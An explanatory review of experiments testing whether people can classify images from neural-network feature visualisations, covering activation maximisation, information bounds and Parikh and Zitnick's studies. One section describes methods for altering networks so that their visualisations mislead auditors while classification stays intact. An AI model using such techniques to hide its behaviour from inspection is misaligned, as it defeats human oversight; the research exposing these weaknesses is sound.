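# Can people classify from a neural network's feature visualisations? Human-as-classifier experiments and what they show

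## What the tests ask, and the terms they use

Feature visualisations are pictures meant to show people what a computer vision system has learned to detect. Researchers make them because a trained neural network is otherwise a very long list of numbers. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) gives the count as 60 million for AlexNet, a widely used image classifier. Human-as-classifier experiments test whether the pictures do show people what the network detects. A person does the classifier's task with the pictures but no other information about the network, and the experimenter compares the person's answers with guessing and sometimes with a machine's answers.

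In one such trial, a participant sees nine synthetic images that a program has produced to activate a single unit, one of the thousands of small detectors inside a network. Next to them are two ordinary photographs, and the participant must say which one also activates the unit strongly. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran trials of this kind with experts and lay people. They told the lay participants that the synthetic images were "favorite images" of a computer program, and asked which photograph would be another favourite. To answer, the participant has to work out what the nine images have in common, perhaps a striped texture or a curved edge, and look for it in the photographs. The experimenters know the right answer because they have run both photographs through the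 network and recorded the unit's response.

If visualisations communicate what a network has learned, a person should be able to do some of the network's classification using only them. People also bring their own knowledge to the pictures, which makes scores harder to interpret, but someone who can only guess has evidently learned little from the visualisations.

### From an image to a label

For a computer, a colour image is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image classifier turns these numbers into a label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "sheep", in two stages. It first computes a feature vector, a list of numbers that represent features of the image, such as the direction of an edge or the presence of a dog's ear. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) write this stage as φ = f(x) in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, where x is the image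 and φ is the feature vector. The classifier then uses φ to compute a score for each category, often as a weighted sum, and picks the category with the highest score.

In older systems, engineers designed f by hand. The best-known design in this literature is the histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG. A HOG program measures how brightness changes around each pixel, counts the changes in each direction within small cells of the image, and rescales the counts over neighbouring cells. The vector therefore records roughly which way the edges run in each part of the picture. It has no explicit entry for colour, and it stays the same if an edge shifts slightly within its cell. The system learns only at the second stage, when an algorithm finds the weights that separate cars from everything else.

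In a convolutional neural network, training sets the features as well. Yosinski and colleagues used a close relative of AlexNet, trained to sort images into 1,000 categories using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its input is an image of 227 by 227 pixels, or about 155,000 numbers, which pass through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of learned weights (a filter) slides across the output of the layer below and produces a weighted sum at every position. The sums from one filter form a channel, a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Pooling steps between some of the layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps. The fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each 13 by 13. Later layers do not produce maps. In the version that *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes, two of them have 4,096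 outputs each. The final layer has one score for each category, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

A unit is one channel or one neuron of such a network. A neuron is a single position in a channel or a single output in the later layers. A unit's activation is a number that rises when its preferred input is present. A channel has an activation at each of its many positions. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, average over all of these positions to get the one number per image that their experiment needs.

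A network's units have no names. In the network that Yosinski and colleagues studied, channel 151 of the fifth layer responds to the faces of humans, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no "face" category. Detecting faces presumably helped the network predict other labels. Other units are harder to describe. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, show one that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to the bodies of cars.

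Partly because of such mixtures, some recent work uses sparse autoencoders instead of studying individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. Only a few of these numbers are active for any one image, and the hope is that each will stand for a single concept. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) visualises the entries of such a list, and *SALVE* (2025) applies to them the same technique that others apply to neurons. Researchers can run the human tests on these entries too, because the tests require only something inside the network whose response to an image is a number.

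### Four kinds of picture

**Synthetic images.** The nine images in the opening trial come from activation maximisation, which means changing an image step by step so that a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. The program usually starts from random noise. For every pixel value, it computes how much the unit's activation would rise if that value went up slightly, and it then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that helps. After many repetitions, the noise has become a picture. The procedure is the reverse of training, as *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) points out: in training the images stay fixed while the weights change, and here the weights stay fixed while the image changes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, state the goal as

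x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − R(x) ]

where x is an image, a(x) is the unit's activation for that image, and R(x) is a penalty called the regulariser. "Argmax" picks out the image for which the expression in brackets is largest, and x* is that image. Each step of the search is then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

with ε₁ and ε₂ setting the size of the step. The search climbs to a local peak, and nothing guarantees that a higher one does not exist elsewhere.

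The regulariser is meant to keep the image within the range of pictures that people can read. Nguyen and colleagues maximised a network's "bell pepper" output without one, and the network classified the result as a bell pepper, but to people it looks like fine-grained noise. Most possible images look like nothing recognisable to people, and a network trained only on photographs may still respond strongly to patterns that no photograph contains. Olah and colleagues trace part of the problem to pooling and to filters that skip positions as they slide. Both leave checkerboard patterns in the derivatives, and the search copies these into the image. Olah and colleagues add that the full explanation is not known.

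One common regulariser, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. Yosinski and colleagues shrink all pixel values a little at each step, so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate, and occasionally blur the image. Randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step removes patterns that work only in one exact position. A much stronger constraint is to search only among the outputs of a second network trained to generate realistic pictures. The images then look far more natural, but it is unclear how much of each image comes from the unit and how much from the generator.

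According to the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, researchers tend to keep a change to the visualisation procedure if the resulting images look more intelligible to them. An intelligible image is therefore weak evidence that the unit itself is intelligible. Testing people on a task with right and wrong answers provides a more independent check.

**Natural images.** A simpler method is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, often the top nine. People can recognise what these images show, and there is no regulariser to choose. However, it may be hard to tell which part of a photograph activates the unit. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a unit responds to a bird on a branch, the viewer cannot tell whether the bird or the branch activates it. The top images can also hide part of what a unit does. Yosinski and colleagues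 found a channel whose top nine images were all associated with dog faces, yet it also responded to flowers on a blanket. For features that respond to only a small spot in an image, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows the patches that activate them most instead of whole photographs.

Olah and colleagues prefer optimisation because, in principle, it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off between searching photographs, which can find only what the collection contains, and optimisation, which can drift away from anything that looks like a natural image. Their method, like several other recent ones, uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. The method steers the model towards images that activate the chosen feature.

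**Feature inversions.** Activation maximisation begins with a unit and needs no particular photograph. Feature inversion begins with a photograph's feature vector and tries to reconstruct an image from it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, look for

x* = argminₓ [ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x) ]

Here x₀ is the original photograph and Φ(x₀) is its feature vector. The first term is the squared distance between that vector and the candidate image's vector, R is again a regulariser, and λ sets its weight. Many different images can match the original vector about equally well, because computing features discards information. Mahendran and Vedaldi treat this as useful, because the differences among the reconstructions show what the vector does not determine. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional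 Networks*, instead learn the inverse from examples, training a second network to produce images from vectors, both for HOG and for learned features.

An **attribution map** shows which parts of one image mattered most to a network's output, usually as a heatmap over the image. A simple version displays the same kind of derivative that activation maximisation uses to change an image. Each map explains one response to one image, so a viewer has to compare many maps to work out what a unit responds to most strongly in general. Olah and colleagues contrast attribution with feature visualisation, whereas Offert, in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017), treats it as one type of feature visualisation.

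### Two ways to use the pictures

In a test-item design, the person classifies the visualisation itself. For example, Vondrick and colleagues took patches of photographs, each containing an object, computed the HOG features of each patch and rebuilt an image from those features alone. Participants saw only the rebuilt image, not the original photograph, and chose one of 20 categories for it, such as bus, sheep or sofa. The aim is to give the person roughly the information that a machine classifier would receive, in visual form.

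In a reference design, the person studies visualisations and then judges other images. In the opening trial, for example, the synthetic images are the references, and the question concerns two photographs that the participant can see in full. The participant doesn't know the unit's rule for responding to the photographs and has to infer it from the references.

A reference design can use pictures that resemble no object, as long as people can match them to something in a photograph. In a test-item design that asks for familiar objects, the picture must be recognisable on its own, unless the experimenters first train people to read it.

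### What the participant has to answer

An experimenter can ask participants for an image's true category, the label the network gives it, or the response of a unit in the network. The correct answers can differ for the same image. Vondrick and colleagues open their paper with a patch of sea water that an object detector had confidently marked as a car. The correct answer is "water" if participants must name the true category, but "car" if they must predict the detector's label.

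Asking people for the true category tests whether the picture preserves enough of the object for them to recognise it. This works for feature inversions, because each reconstructs a photograph whose content is known. It makes less sense for an image generated from noise, which has no original photograph, so the experimenter can only ask which output or unit the image was meant to excite.

Predicting the network's label is closer to the usual aim of explanation. It is a form of forward simulation, which Borowski and colleagues describe as a task where participants receive an input and an explanation and guess what the model computes. Images that the network misclassifies are especially informative here, because participants cannot find the right answer just by recognising the object.

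A question about a unit's response also concerns what the model computes, but before the final label. The response is a number that few people could estimate directly, so experimenters ask which of two images activates the unit more. Zimmermann and colleagues avoid technical language by asking which image a machine "favored" more.

Most of these experiments use forced choice, in which the participant must pick one of a fixed number of answers. These answers can be scored mechanically, whereas free descriptions would require someone to decide whether "something furry" is a correct account of a dog detector. The expected score from random guessing is also known in advance. With k options it is 1/k, called the chance level, which is 50% for two photographs and 5% for 20 categories. If some categories come up more often than others, a participant can beat 1/k without looking at the pictures by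 always naming the most common one.

Chance is also an average, and a guesser's score over a few trials can be well above or below it. Zimmermann and colleagues gave each participant 18 main trials with two options each. Someone guessing every time would get nine right on average, but would get 12 or more right about one time in eight. One person's score is therefore weak evidence, so experimenters pool many participants. Borowski and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues also include a condition with no reference images, because the photographs alone may give people some basis for an answer.

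## What a human score can and cannot show

Suppose people name 38% of objects correctly from pictures of feature vectors, when guessing would give 5%. They must have learned something from the pictures. What this implies about the features depends on how people got information about the right answer, which differs between test-item and reference designs.

### The information chain in a test-item design

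In a test-item design, information about the correct answer travels along a chain:

true label → image → feature vector → visualisation → human answer

The label "sheep" partly determines what a photograph of a sheep looks like, and each later step uses only the output of the step before it. For example, the program that draws the visualisation receives the feature vector but not the photograph.

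Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and it takes log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits, to identify one of 20 equally likely categories. The data-processing inequality is a theorem about chains like the one above. No step can increase the information about the label:

I(label; answer) ≤ I(label; visualisation) ≤ I(label; feature vector) ≤ I(label; image)

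A step can lose information or put it into a more convenient form, but it cannot restore what an earlier step lost. This is true even of a visualisation program that has learned from thousands of photographs what sheep look like. The program can add a convincing fleece to a vague outline, but if the feature vectors do not distinguish sheep from cows, it will also add fleeces to some of the cows.

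A human score therefore sets a lower bound on what the features contain. It also sets a lower bound on the accuracy of the best possible classifier of the feature vectors, because the visualisation program and the person together are one such classifier. A particular machine classifier may do worse than they do, for instance because it can use only weighted sums.

A human score never sets an upper bound on how much information about the label the features contain, because people can score at chance even when the features determine the label completely. For example, if an experimenter shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same fixed order, the pictures would lose no information, since anyone who knew the order could undo the shuffle. But they would look like noise, and most participants would be guessing.

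The lower bound holds only if label information can reach the answer solely through the feature vector. Some information bypasses the vector if participants have already seen the original photographs, or if an experimenter makes several reconstructions and keeps the one that looks most like the true object.

### From accuracy to bits

Fano's inequality turns an accuracy into a minimum amount of information. For K equally likely categories and an accuracy of p,

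I(label; answer) ≥ log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

The first term is the uncertainty about the label before the person answers. The other two terms subtract the most uncertainty that could remain afterwards. One covers whether the answer is right, and the other covers which of the remaining K − 1 categories is correct if it is wrong.

With 20 categories and an accuracy of 38%, the bound is 4.32 − 0.53 − 3.06, or about 0.73 bits. With an accuracy of 19%, it is 4.32 − 0.46 − 3.69, or about 0.18 bits. Halving the accuracy here cuts the guaranteed information to about a quarter. At 5%, the chance level, the bound is zero. The object-naming study by Vondrick and colleagues has accuracies close to 38% and 19%.

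These minimums are low because the inequality allows for the least informative pattern of mistakes, in which wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 19 categories. Real mistakes are usually more regular. If people who fail to recognise a sheep nearly always answer "cow", their wrong answers also carry information. A participant who consistently mixed up all 20 names would score 0%, but anyone who knew the pattern could recover every label. A table of which categories people confuse can therefore be more informative than the accuracy alone. The calculation also assumes that p is the long-run accuracy, so a score from a few trials gives only a rough estimate of the bound.

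### Why the chain differs in a reference design

In a reference design, the visualisations carry information about the network, not about the test photographs:

unit → visualisation → the participant's idea of the unit's rule → answer

The participant uses the photographs only at the last step, when applying the supposed rule to them. The data-processing inequality still applies, but now to information about the unit, so for a given pair of photographs, the answers cannot contain more of that information than the visualisations do.

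A participant can give the right answer without learning anything about the unit. Suppose one photograph shows a busy street and the other a plain sky, and most units in the network respond more strongly to busy images. Someone who always picks the busier photograph will score above 50% even without seeing any visualisations. Putting that score into Fano's inequality with K = 2 would overstate what the visualisations contributed. The condition without reference images measures this effect.

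### Explanations for low and high scores

A low score has at least four possible causes, and people can score highly without any insight into the network. Testing each explanation requires a different control.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low score:** the features contain little information about the answer | Train a machine classifier on the feature vectors | The machine also scores low |
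| **Low score:** the picture loses information that the features contain | Train one machine on the pictures and another on the vectors | The machine trained on the pictures does worse |
| **Low score:** people cannot use what the picture contains | Compare people with a machine trained on the same pictures, or give people practice with feedback | The machine does better, or people improve with practice |
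| **Low score:** the question is hard whatever the picture | Show the original photographs in a test-item design, or natural images that activate the unit in a reference design | People still score low |
| **High score:** prior knowledge of objects and images is enough | Remove the reference images, or replace them with those of another unit | The score stays high |
| **High score:** the wrong answers are easy to rule out | Use wrong answers that closely resemble the right one | The score falls |

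Comparing people with a machine trained on the same pictures helps to separate what a picture contains from what people can get out of it. If people score 20% and the machine scores 60%, the pictures contain information that people are not using. If both score 20%, the pictures may contain little information, or they may contain information that neither learner can use, since a machine's score is also only a lower bound on what the pictures contain. The machine may train on thousands of labelled pictures, whereas the person may see only a few but has a lifetime of looking at objects. Any report of a gap between their scores needs to describe what each had to learn from.

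In test-item designs, people cannot work out from prior knowledge alone which object produced a particular feature vector, so a high score still shows that the vectors distinguish the categories. However, it does not show that the classifier uses the same information as people, who may draw on prior knowledge to recognise a sheep by its outline in a rebuilt image when the classifier relies mainly on the grass. Asking people to predict the network's label for images it misclassifies can reveal this difference.

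### Networks altered to show misleading pictures

None of these controls directly tests whether a clear picture of a unit is also a correct one. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the human experiments of Borowski and colleagues, examined this for activation maximisation in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They first altered networks so that the synthetic images were wrong but the networks classified photographs almost exactly as before.

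Their first method, the "fooling circuit", exploits the fact that the images produced during activation maximisation look unlike photographs at every stage of the search. Let F be the unit's original response to an image, and D the response of any other unit that the adversary chooses. A small classifier, E, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The altered unit, A, is then

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

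where k is at least as large as any response of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and the second is F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so the first term is D and the second is zero. The altered unit therefore behaves like the original on photographs, while activation maximisation produces a picture of D.

The circuit's classifier was right for 99.49% of the test images. Building the circuit into Inception-V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, lowered the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.15% to 68.74%. Geirhos and colleagues made one unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa by storing the painting's pixel values as a filter's weights. In another version, each unit in the last layer showed the visualisation of the unit 100 places along the list.

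The other method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that activation maximisation usually drives a unit far beyond the activation that any photograph produces. Geirhos and colleagues added filters that stay at zero within the natural range and dominate above it. In the network ResNet-50, they gave all 512 units of one layer nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy. They note that a similar alteration could change which natural images activate a unit most, if the added filters became dominant at a lower activation.

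In such a network, even a participant who reads the synthetic images perfectly would choose the wrong photographs. These attacks require someone with access to the network and a motive to deceive, such as a company that wants to hide a bias from an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a detector for any one attack is easy to build once people know about the attack. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) adds that anyone who inspects a network's architecture can easily find extra components of this kind, and proposes an attack that changes the weights instead.

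### Natural and synthetic images in unaltered networks

Deliberate sabotage is rare, so a more general concern is whether ordinary networks also process synthetic images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues studied this for units in the last layer of Inception-V1, each of which stands for one known category. They picked ten categories at random and made ten synthetic images for each. At each layer, they then measured how similarly a synthetic image and a photograph of the same category activated the units, using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the units from least to most active. They rescaled the correlation so that 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs from the same category and 0 that of two photographs from different categories.

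The result was close to 0 for the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, the activations for photographs of a category were no more similar to the activations for its synthetic images than to the activations for photographs of unrelated things, such as flowers or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third.

A reviewer asked whether this happened simply because the synthetic images were unlike the network's training data. To check, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the comparison values with two other sets of photographs, one containing only objects outside ImageNet's categories. Photographs of the same category in these sets were still much more similar to each other than synthetic images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So either unfamiliarity is not the cause, or the synthetic images are far more unfamiliar than these photographs.

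The finding could explain a low score in a reference design, since a participant may correctly see what a synthetic image contains and still learn little about how the network responds to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the finding may explain why people did better with natural reference images in earlier experiments. But they tested only one network this way, and they present the measure as a necessary but not sufficient check. If all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass could pass the check and still mislead the viewer about what activates the unit.

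Geirhos and colleagues also looked for silent units, which do not respond to any photograph in the ImageNet training set. In three ResNet-family networks, between 2.28% and 4.36% of individual neurons and up to 0.69% of whole channels were silent. Inception-V1 had almost none. The synthetic images for silent channels looked much like those for other channels, so a synthetic image of a pattern does not prove that the network uses that pattern to classify photographs.

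### What the proof rules out

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether a better version of activation maximisation could solve the problem. In their proof, they treat a unit as a function f that assigns each possible image a number between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the images with the highest and lowest responses and both values, all without error, which is more than a real visualisation provides. The viewer may then use any method to predict f(x) for a new image x.

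Without looking at the images, the viewer could always predict the value halfway between the highest and lowest responses and never be wrong by more than half the range. The proof shows that no method can guarantee a smaller maximum error if the viewer knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network. In that case, no method can guarantee the right answer even to the easier question of whether the response to x is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

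A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose an image is a single brightness value between 0 and 1, and a unit's response is lowest at 0.2 and highest at 0.8. One such unit stays at its minimum until brightness 0.5, then climbs to its maximum at 0.8. Another starts to climb at 0.2, reaches its maximum at 0.5 and stays there. Neural networks can compute both functions, and the viewer receives the same information in both cases. But at 0.5 one unit is at its minimum and the other at its maximum, so any single prediction is wrong by at least half the range for at least one of them.

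Most additional assumptions do not make a guarantee possible. The same limit applies if the viewer knows that training has minimised the network's average error, that the function consists of straight pieces, or that it only rises or only falls. For convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, the maximum error might be smaller, but it cannot be guaranteed to be less than a quarter of the range. If the viewer knows that the response changes only slowly as the image changes, the easier question may have a reliable answer. Of the types of function that Geirhos and colleagues considered, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input number can be predicted exactly with a guarantee.

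Geirhos and colleagues explain that this does not contradict the experiments of Borowski and colleagues, in which people predicted units' responses better than chance. A guarantee must hold for every possible unit and image, whereas the experiments tested particular units with photographs chosen for their extreme responses. People's way of interpreting the visualisations may suit those units. But for each unit where it works, another possible unit would have the same visualisations and make the same interpretation fail, and viewers currently cannot tell in advance which kind they are looking at.

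Researchers do not yet know how often training produces the second kind of unit. Geirhos and colleagues stress that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they do not show that networks usually learn them. Human experiments can provide evidence on this. Good scores on a random sample of units would suggest that people's reading of the pictures fits the units that training tends to produce, though no theorem guarantees that it fits any particular untested unit.

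The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues found limited support for this, using human scores that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had collected for 84 units of Inception-V1. People did somewhat better on units for which activation maximisation, starting from a photograph, began in a nearly straight line (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle of the turns and the human score). A measure of straightness over the whole search showed no relationship with the human score, and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

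### The authors' advice and later replies

Geirhos and colleagues write that their findings are "not meant to suggest that feature visualisations are a 'dead end'". They recommend using the images for exploration, to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. They also advise researchers to combine the images with other methods, including natural images, and to run the similarity check on any new visualisation technique.

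Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, responded with a technique designed to pass the check. It maximises the score for a category while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels, and it starts from an image to which the network assigns roughly equal probabilities for all categories. For 11 categories in the network ResNet-18, they compared activations with the average activations over 100 photographs of the category. The rank correlation was 0.54 for their synthetic images and 0.50 for individual photographs. In three examples, the technique of Olah and colleagues gave only 0.22 to 0.33. So the low similarity that Geirhos and colleagues found is not inevitable. But Tagade and Rumbelow had tuned their procedure for this measure, so their result is weaker evidence than success on an independent test.

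Tagade and Rumbelow also object that the proof's standard is too strict. They point out that two networks can do equally well on a set of test images and still differ on some future image, yet researchers keep using test sets. This is a fair argument against treating the proof as settling whether feature visualisations are useful. But the comparison is inexact, because a random sample of test images supports an estimate of a network's average accuracy on similar images, and a unit's most extreme images are not a random sample.

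*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a photograph instead of noise. It increases a unit's activation while keeping the activations in an early layer close to those of the original. The paper confirms that, inside the network, conventional synthetic images have low similarity to photographs, while accentuated photographs have high similarity. Realistic results can still mislead. In one example, maximising the "school bus" output for a photograph of an iguana changed the image substantially, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the original.

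The paper also includes a human test in which participants chose which of two similar images strongly activated a unit. They scored 50.3% without an explanation, 55.9% with natural images that activate the unit, and 58.4% with accentuated photographs. The score without an explanation suggests that the two images alone gave people almost no help. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but each average has a standard error of about five percentage points, twice the difference between the scores for accentuated photographs and natural images.

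## People trained on abstract pictures of feature vectors

In 2010, people were far better than computer vision systems at recognising objects and scenes in difficult photographs. In *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition*, Parikh and Zitnick (2010) considered three explanations: people extract better features from images, they are better at learning categories from features, or they have learned from more examples. To separate these, they replaced the photographs with the feature vectors that the machines received, drawn as abstract patterns. People learned the categories from labelled patterns and were tested on others. If people's advantage lay in how they learn, they should still beat the machines when given the same features.

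Participants in this test-item design do not have to recognise anything. A pattern drawn from a kitchen's feature vector looks nothing like a kitchen, so knowing what kitchens look like does not help.

### The same numbers for people and machines

Parikh and Zitnick used five sets of photographs. One had eight kinds of outdoor scene, such as coasts and highways, and another had eight kinds of indoor scene, such as kitchens and gyms. Two had eight kinds of object each, from a difficult collection called PASCAL, and the last had six kinds of object from the easier Caltech collection.

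The experiments used several types of hand-designed feature. A colour histogram counts how many pixels fall into each of a fixed set of colours. A texture histogram records how strongly edges run in each direction, at several scales, but not where they are. The gist descriptor makes similar measurements separately for each block of the image, so it keeps some of the layout. The PASCAL objects also had attributes, which are yes-or-no properties, such as "round" or "furry", that people had supplied.

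Ten machine classifiers learned from these vectors. The simplest, nearest neighbour, gives a test item the label of the most similar training vector. Nearest class mean compares the item with the average vector of each category. Four were support vector machines, which separate categories with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The others included a decision tree and a small neural network.

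The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks. Parikh and Zitnick had 25 workers classify each test item for each combination of dataset, feature type and training set that they gave to people. The workers classified the same 96 test items as the machines (72 for the Caltech set). The labelled training patterns appeared together in an area of about 800 by 600 pixels so that workers would not have to scroll.

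To calculate the human scores, Parikh and Zitnick dropped anyone who had labelled fewer than 20 items, ranked the remaining workers by accuracy and averaged the top quarter. Workers on the site vary in how carefully they work, and this rule brought the scores into line with those the two researchers had obtained themselves in pilot tests.

### People scored below the best machine

On every dataset, people scored below the best machine classifier and about as well as nearest neighbour. For the indoor scenes, each photograph became a vector of 16 numbers, and people and machines both had 32 training examples per category. Guessing would give 12.5%. Parikh and Zitnick published these scores only as bar charts, in which neither people nor any of the ten machines get much above 40%. People did far better than the machines when they saw the original indoor photographs, but lost that advantage when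 they had only the 16 numbers.

The same features also helped both people and machines. Both did better with gist and texture than with colour, and both did much better on the PASCAL objects with the attributes. When Parikh and Zitnick added random numbers to the vectors, the accuracy of both people and machines fell.

Averaging only the top quarter of workers inflates the human scores, because some workers reach the top quarter by luck. Suppose every worker had a true accuracy of 40% and labelled 20 items. Their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the top quarter would average about 54%. If each had labelled all 96 items, the top quarter would still average about 46%. People fell short of the best machine even with inflated scores, so the finding that they are not better learners on this task is fairly safe. The similarity to nearest neighbour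 is less secure, since a typical worker may have done worse. A smaller bias favours the machines, because the best machine's score is the highest of ten on the same test items and so is also partly luck.

### Four ways to draw one vector

Before the main experiments, Parikh and Zitnick tested four ways of drawing the vectors on one task, which they do not name. Workers scored 34% when each number set the height of a coloured bar, 47% when it set the brightness of a square in a grid, 50% when it set the square's colour on a heat map, and 47% when it set the area of a coloured square. They used the heat map from then on because workers scored highest with it, which is another choice in people's favour. They give no margins of error for the four scores, and the order of the last three could easily be chance. The gap between the bars and the rest is much larger.

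The vectors contained the same information each time, so this directly shows that a low human score may come from the picture and not from the features. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on how much information about the label each score implies. If the task had eight categories, as four of the five datasets did, and the scores are taken at face value, the bound is about 0.22 bits for the 34% score with bars and about 0.60 bits for the 50% score with the heat map. An experimenter who had tried only the bars would have credited the same features with less than half as much information. There is also no reason to think that the heat map is the best possible drawing.

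In *Human-Debugging of Machines* (2011), Parikh and Zitnick acknowledge that performance on such tasks is "clearly a function of the chosen visualization". They write that an ideal picture would engage people's natural way of seeing while controlling what information they get. One candidate is the Chernoff face, a cartoon face in which each number sets one facial feature, such as the width of the mouth. People are very sensitive to small differences between faces. But the method can show at most 18 numbers, and many of the vectors in the 2010 experiments had 32 or more.

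A heat map also adds a spatial arrangement that the vector does not contain, and people tend to see a cluster of similar squares as one shape. In a colour histogram, the order of the entries is arbitrary, so two squares may be adjacent for no reason. None of the ten machine classifiers uses the order. Nearest neighbour, for example, adds up the differences over all entries and gets the same total however they are arranged. People were therefore solving a slightly different problem from the machines, even though both had the same numbers. Redrawing each set of vectors with the squares in several random orders would have shown how much the arrangement affected the human scores.

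Work on star glyphs, another kind of drawing, suggests that order does affect what people see. A star glyph draws each number as the length of a spoke and joins the tips into an outline, so reordering the numbers changes its shape. *Shape-driven Coordinate Ordering for Star Glyph Sets via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a program that searches for an order that gives different categories different shapes. Thirty graduate students chose whether the program's drawings or the original ones better distinguished the categories. They preferred the program's order in 661 of 900 answers and the original in 172, and could not decide in the other 67. However, the students could already see the categories in different colours, and the study did not test whether a better order helps people classify new items.

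*Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning* (Hanson, Caglar and Hanson, 2018) summarises many experiments in which people easily learned categories that depended on a few features they could attend to separately, but had more trouble when they had to combine all the features at once. Earlier research had found that a neural network with one hidden layer learned both kinds of category equally easily. If telling a kitchen from a gym means combining small differences across 16 squares, it is the kind of task people find hard.

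### More examples, and exact copies

The machines kept improving as Parikh and Zitnick increased the number of training examples per category from 2 to 100, but people's accuracy levelled off at between 4 and 16 examples. It also did not rise as workers answered more questions. Parikh and Zitnick conclude that people may be less able than machines to use large amounts of training data for this sort of pattern matching.

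The levelling off may also reflect how many patterns workers were willing or able to inspect on one page. One comparison, on the Caltech images, used 64 examples of each of six categories and vectors of 200 numbers. Fitting all 384 patterns into 800 by 600 pixels would leave each one a square about 35 pixels wide, and each number in it a cell less than three pixels wide. Few people would study hundreds of such patterns for a small payment. The levelling off is therefore weak evidence of how people learn from examples over weeks or years.

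Parikh and Zitnick also included exact copies of some training patterns among the test items. A nearest-neighbour classifier matches each copy to its original, so it labels every copy correctly unless identical training patterns have different labels. People were no more accurate on the copies than on new items. The paper reports 48% accuracy but doesn't make clear whether this is for the copies, the new items or both. On their conference poster, Parikh and Zitnick infer that people "don't seem to use nearest-neighbor", even though people's scores were similar to that method's.

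The test cannot show whether people formed a general impression of each category or compared each test item with only a few of the examples. But it shows a limit on human scores more clearly than any other result in the study. For the copied items, the correct answer was among the labelled patterns workers had been given, so missing information cannot explain any of their errors.

### Whether better features explain people's advantage

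Parikh and Zitnick argue by elimination that features are the likely reason people classify photographs much better than machines do. People are not much better than machines with feature vectors, so their way of learning is probably not the reason. They also gain little from extra examples, so the amount of data is probably not the reason either. Parikh and Zitnick support this with an analysis of variance on the machine experiments, which compares how much accuracy changes with each factor. The choice of features had the largest effect on nearly all the datasets. The exception was the indoor scenes, where the machines did poorly whatever the settings.

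The first step assumes that people learn from heat maps in the same way as they learn from photographs. But people might have an excellent way of learning that works only on objects and scenes, which they could not have used in the experiment. Parikh and Zitnick acknowledge in their 2011 paper that they cannot ensure that tasks with abstract pictures are natural for people.

The argument about data is even weaker, because the experiment varied only how many heat maps people saw in one session. A person's ability to extract useful features from a photograph may itself depend on years of seeing, in which case data and features are not competing explanations. The same is true of a convolutional network, which learns its features by training on photographs.

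The result of the analysis of variance depends on which options the experimenters included. The effect of features was largest for the PASCAL objects, where one option was attributes supplied by people. Parikh and Zitnick warn that someone may label an object "furry" only after recognising it as a cat, which makes the attributes look more useful than they would be if a program had to compute them.

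Parikh and Zitnick also tested people, without any training, on altered photographs of the outdoor scenes. One version divided each photograph into blocks and shuffled the pixels inside each block, which kept the overall layout but destroyed the detail. The other shuffled the blocks themselves, which kept the detail but destroyed the layout. People still classified both versions well when the photographs were high-resolution. Their accuracy fell sharply only when both layout and detail were poor. Parikh and Zitnick conclude that people adapt to whatever an image offers rather than relying on a fixed set of features. People probably also choose for themselves which blobs and contrasts to look for in a heat map, so even an abstract picture does not fully control which features they use.

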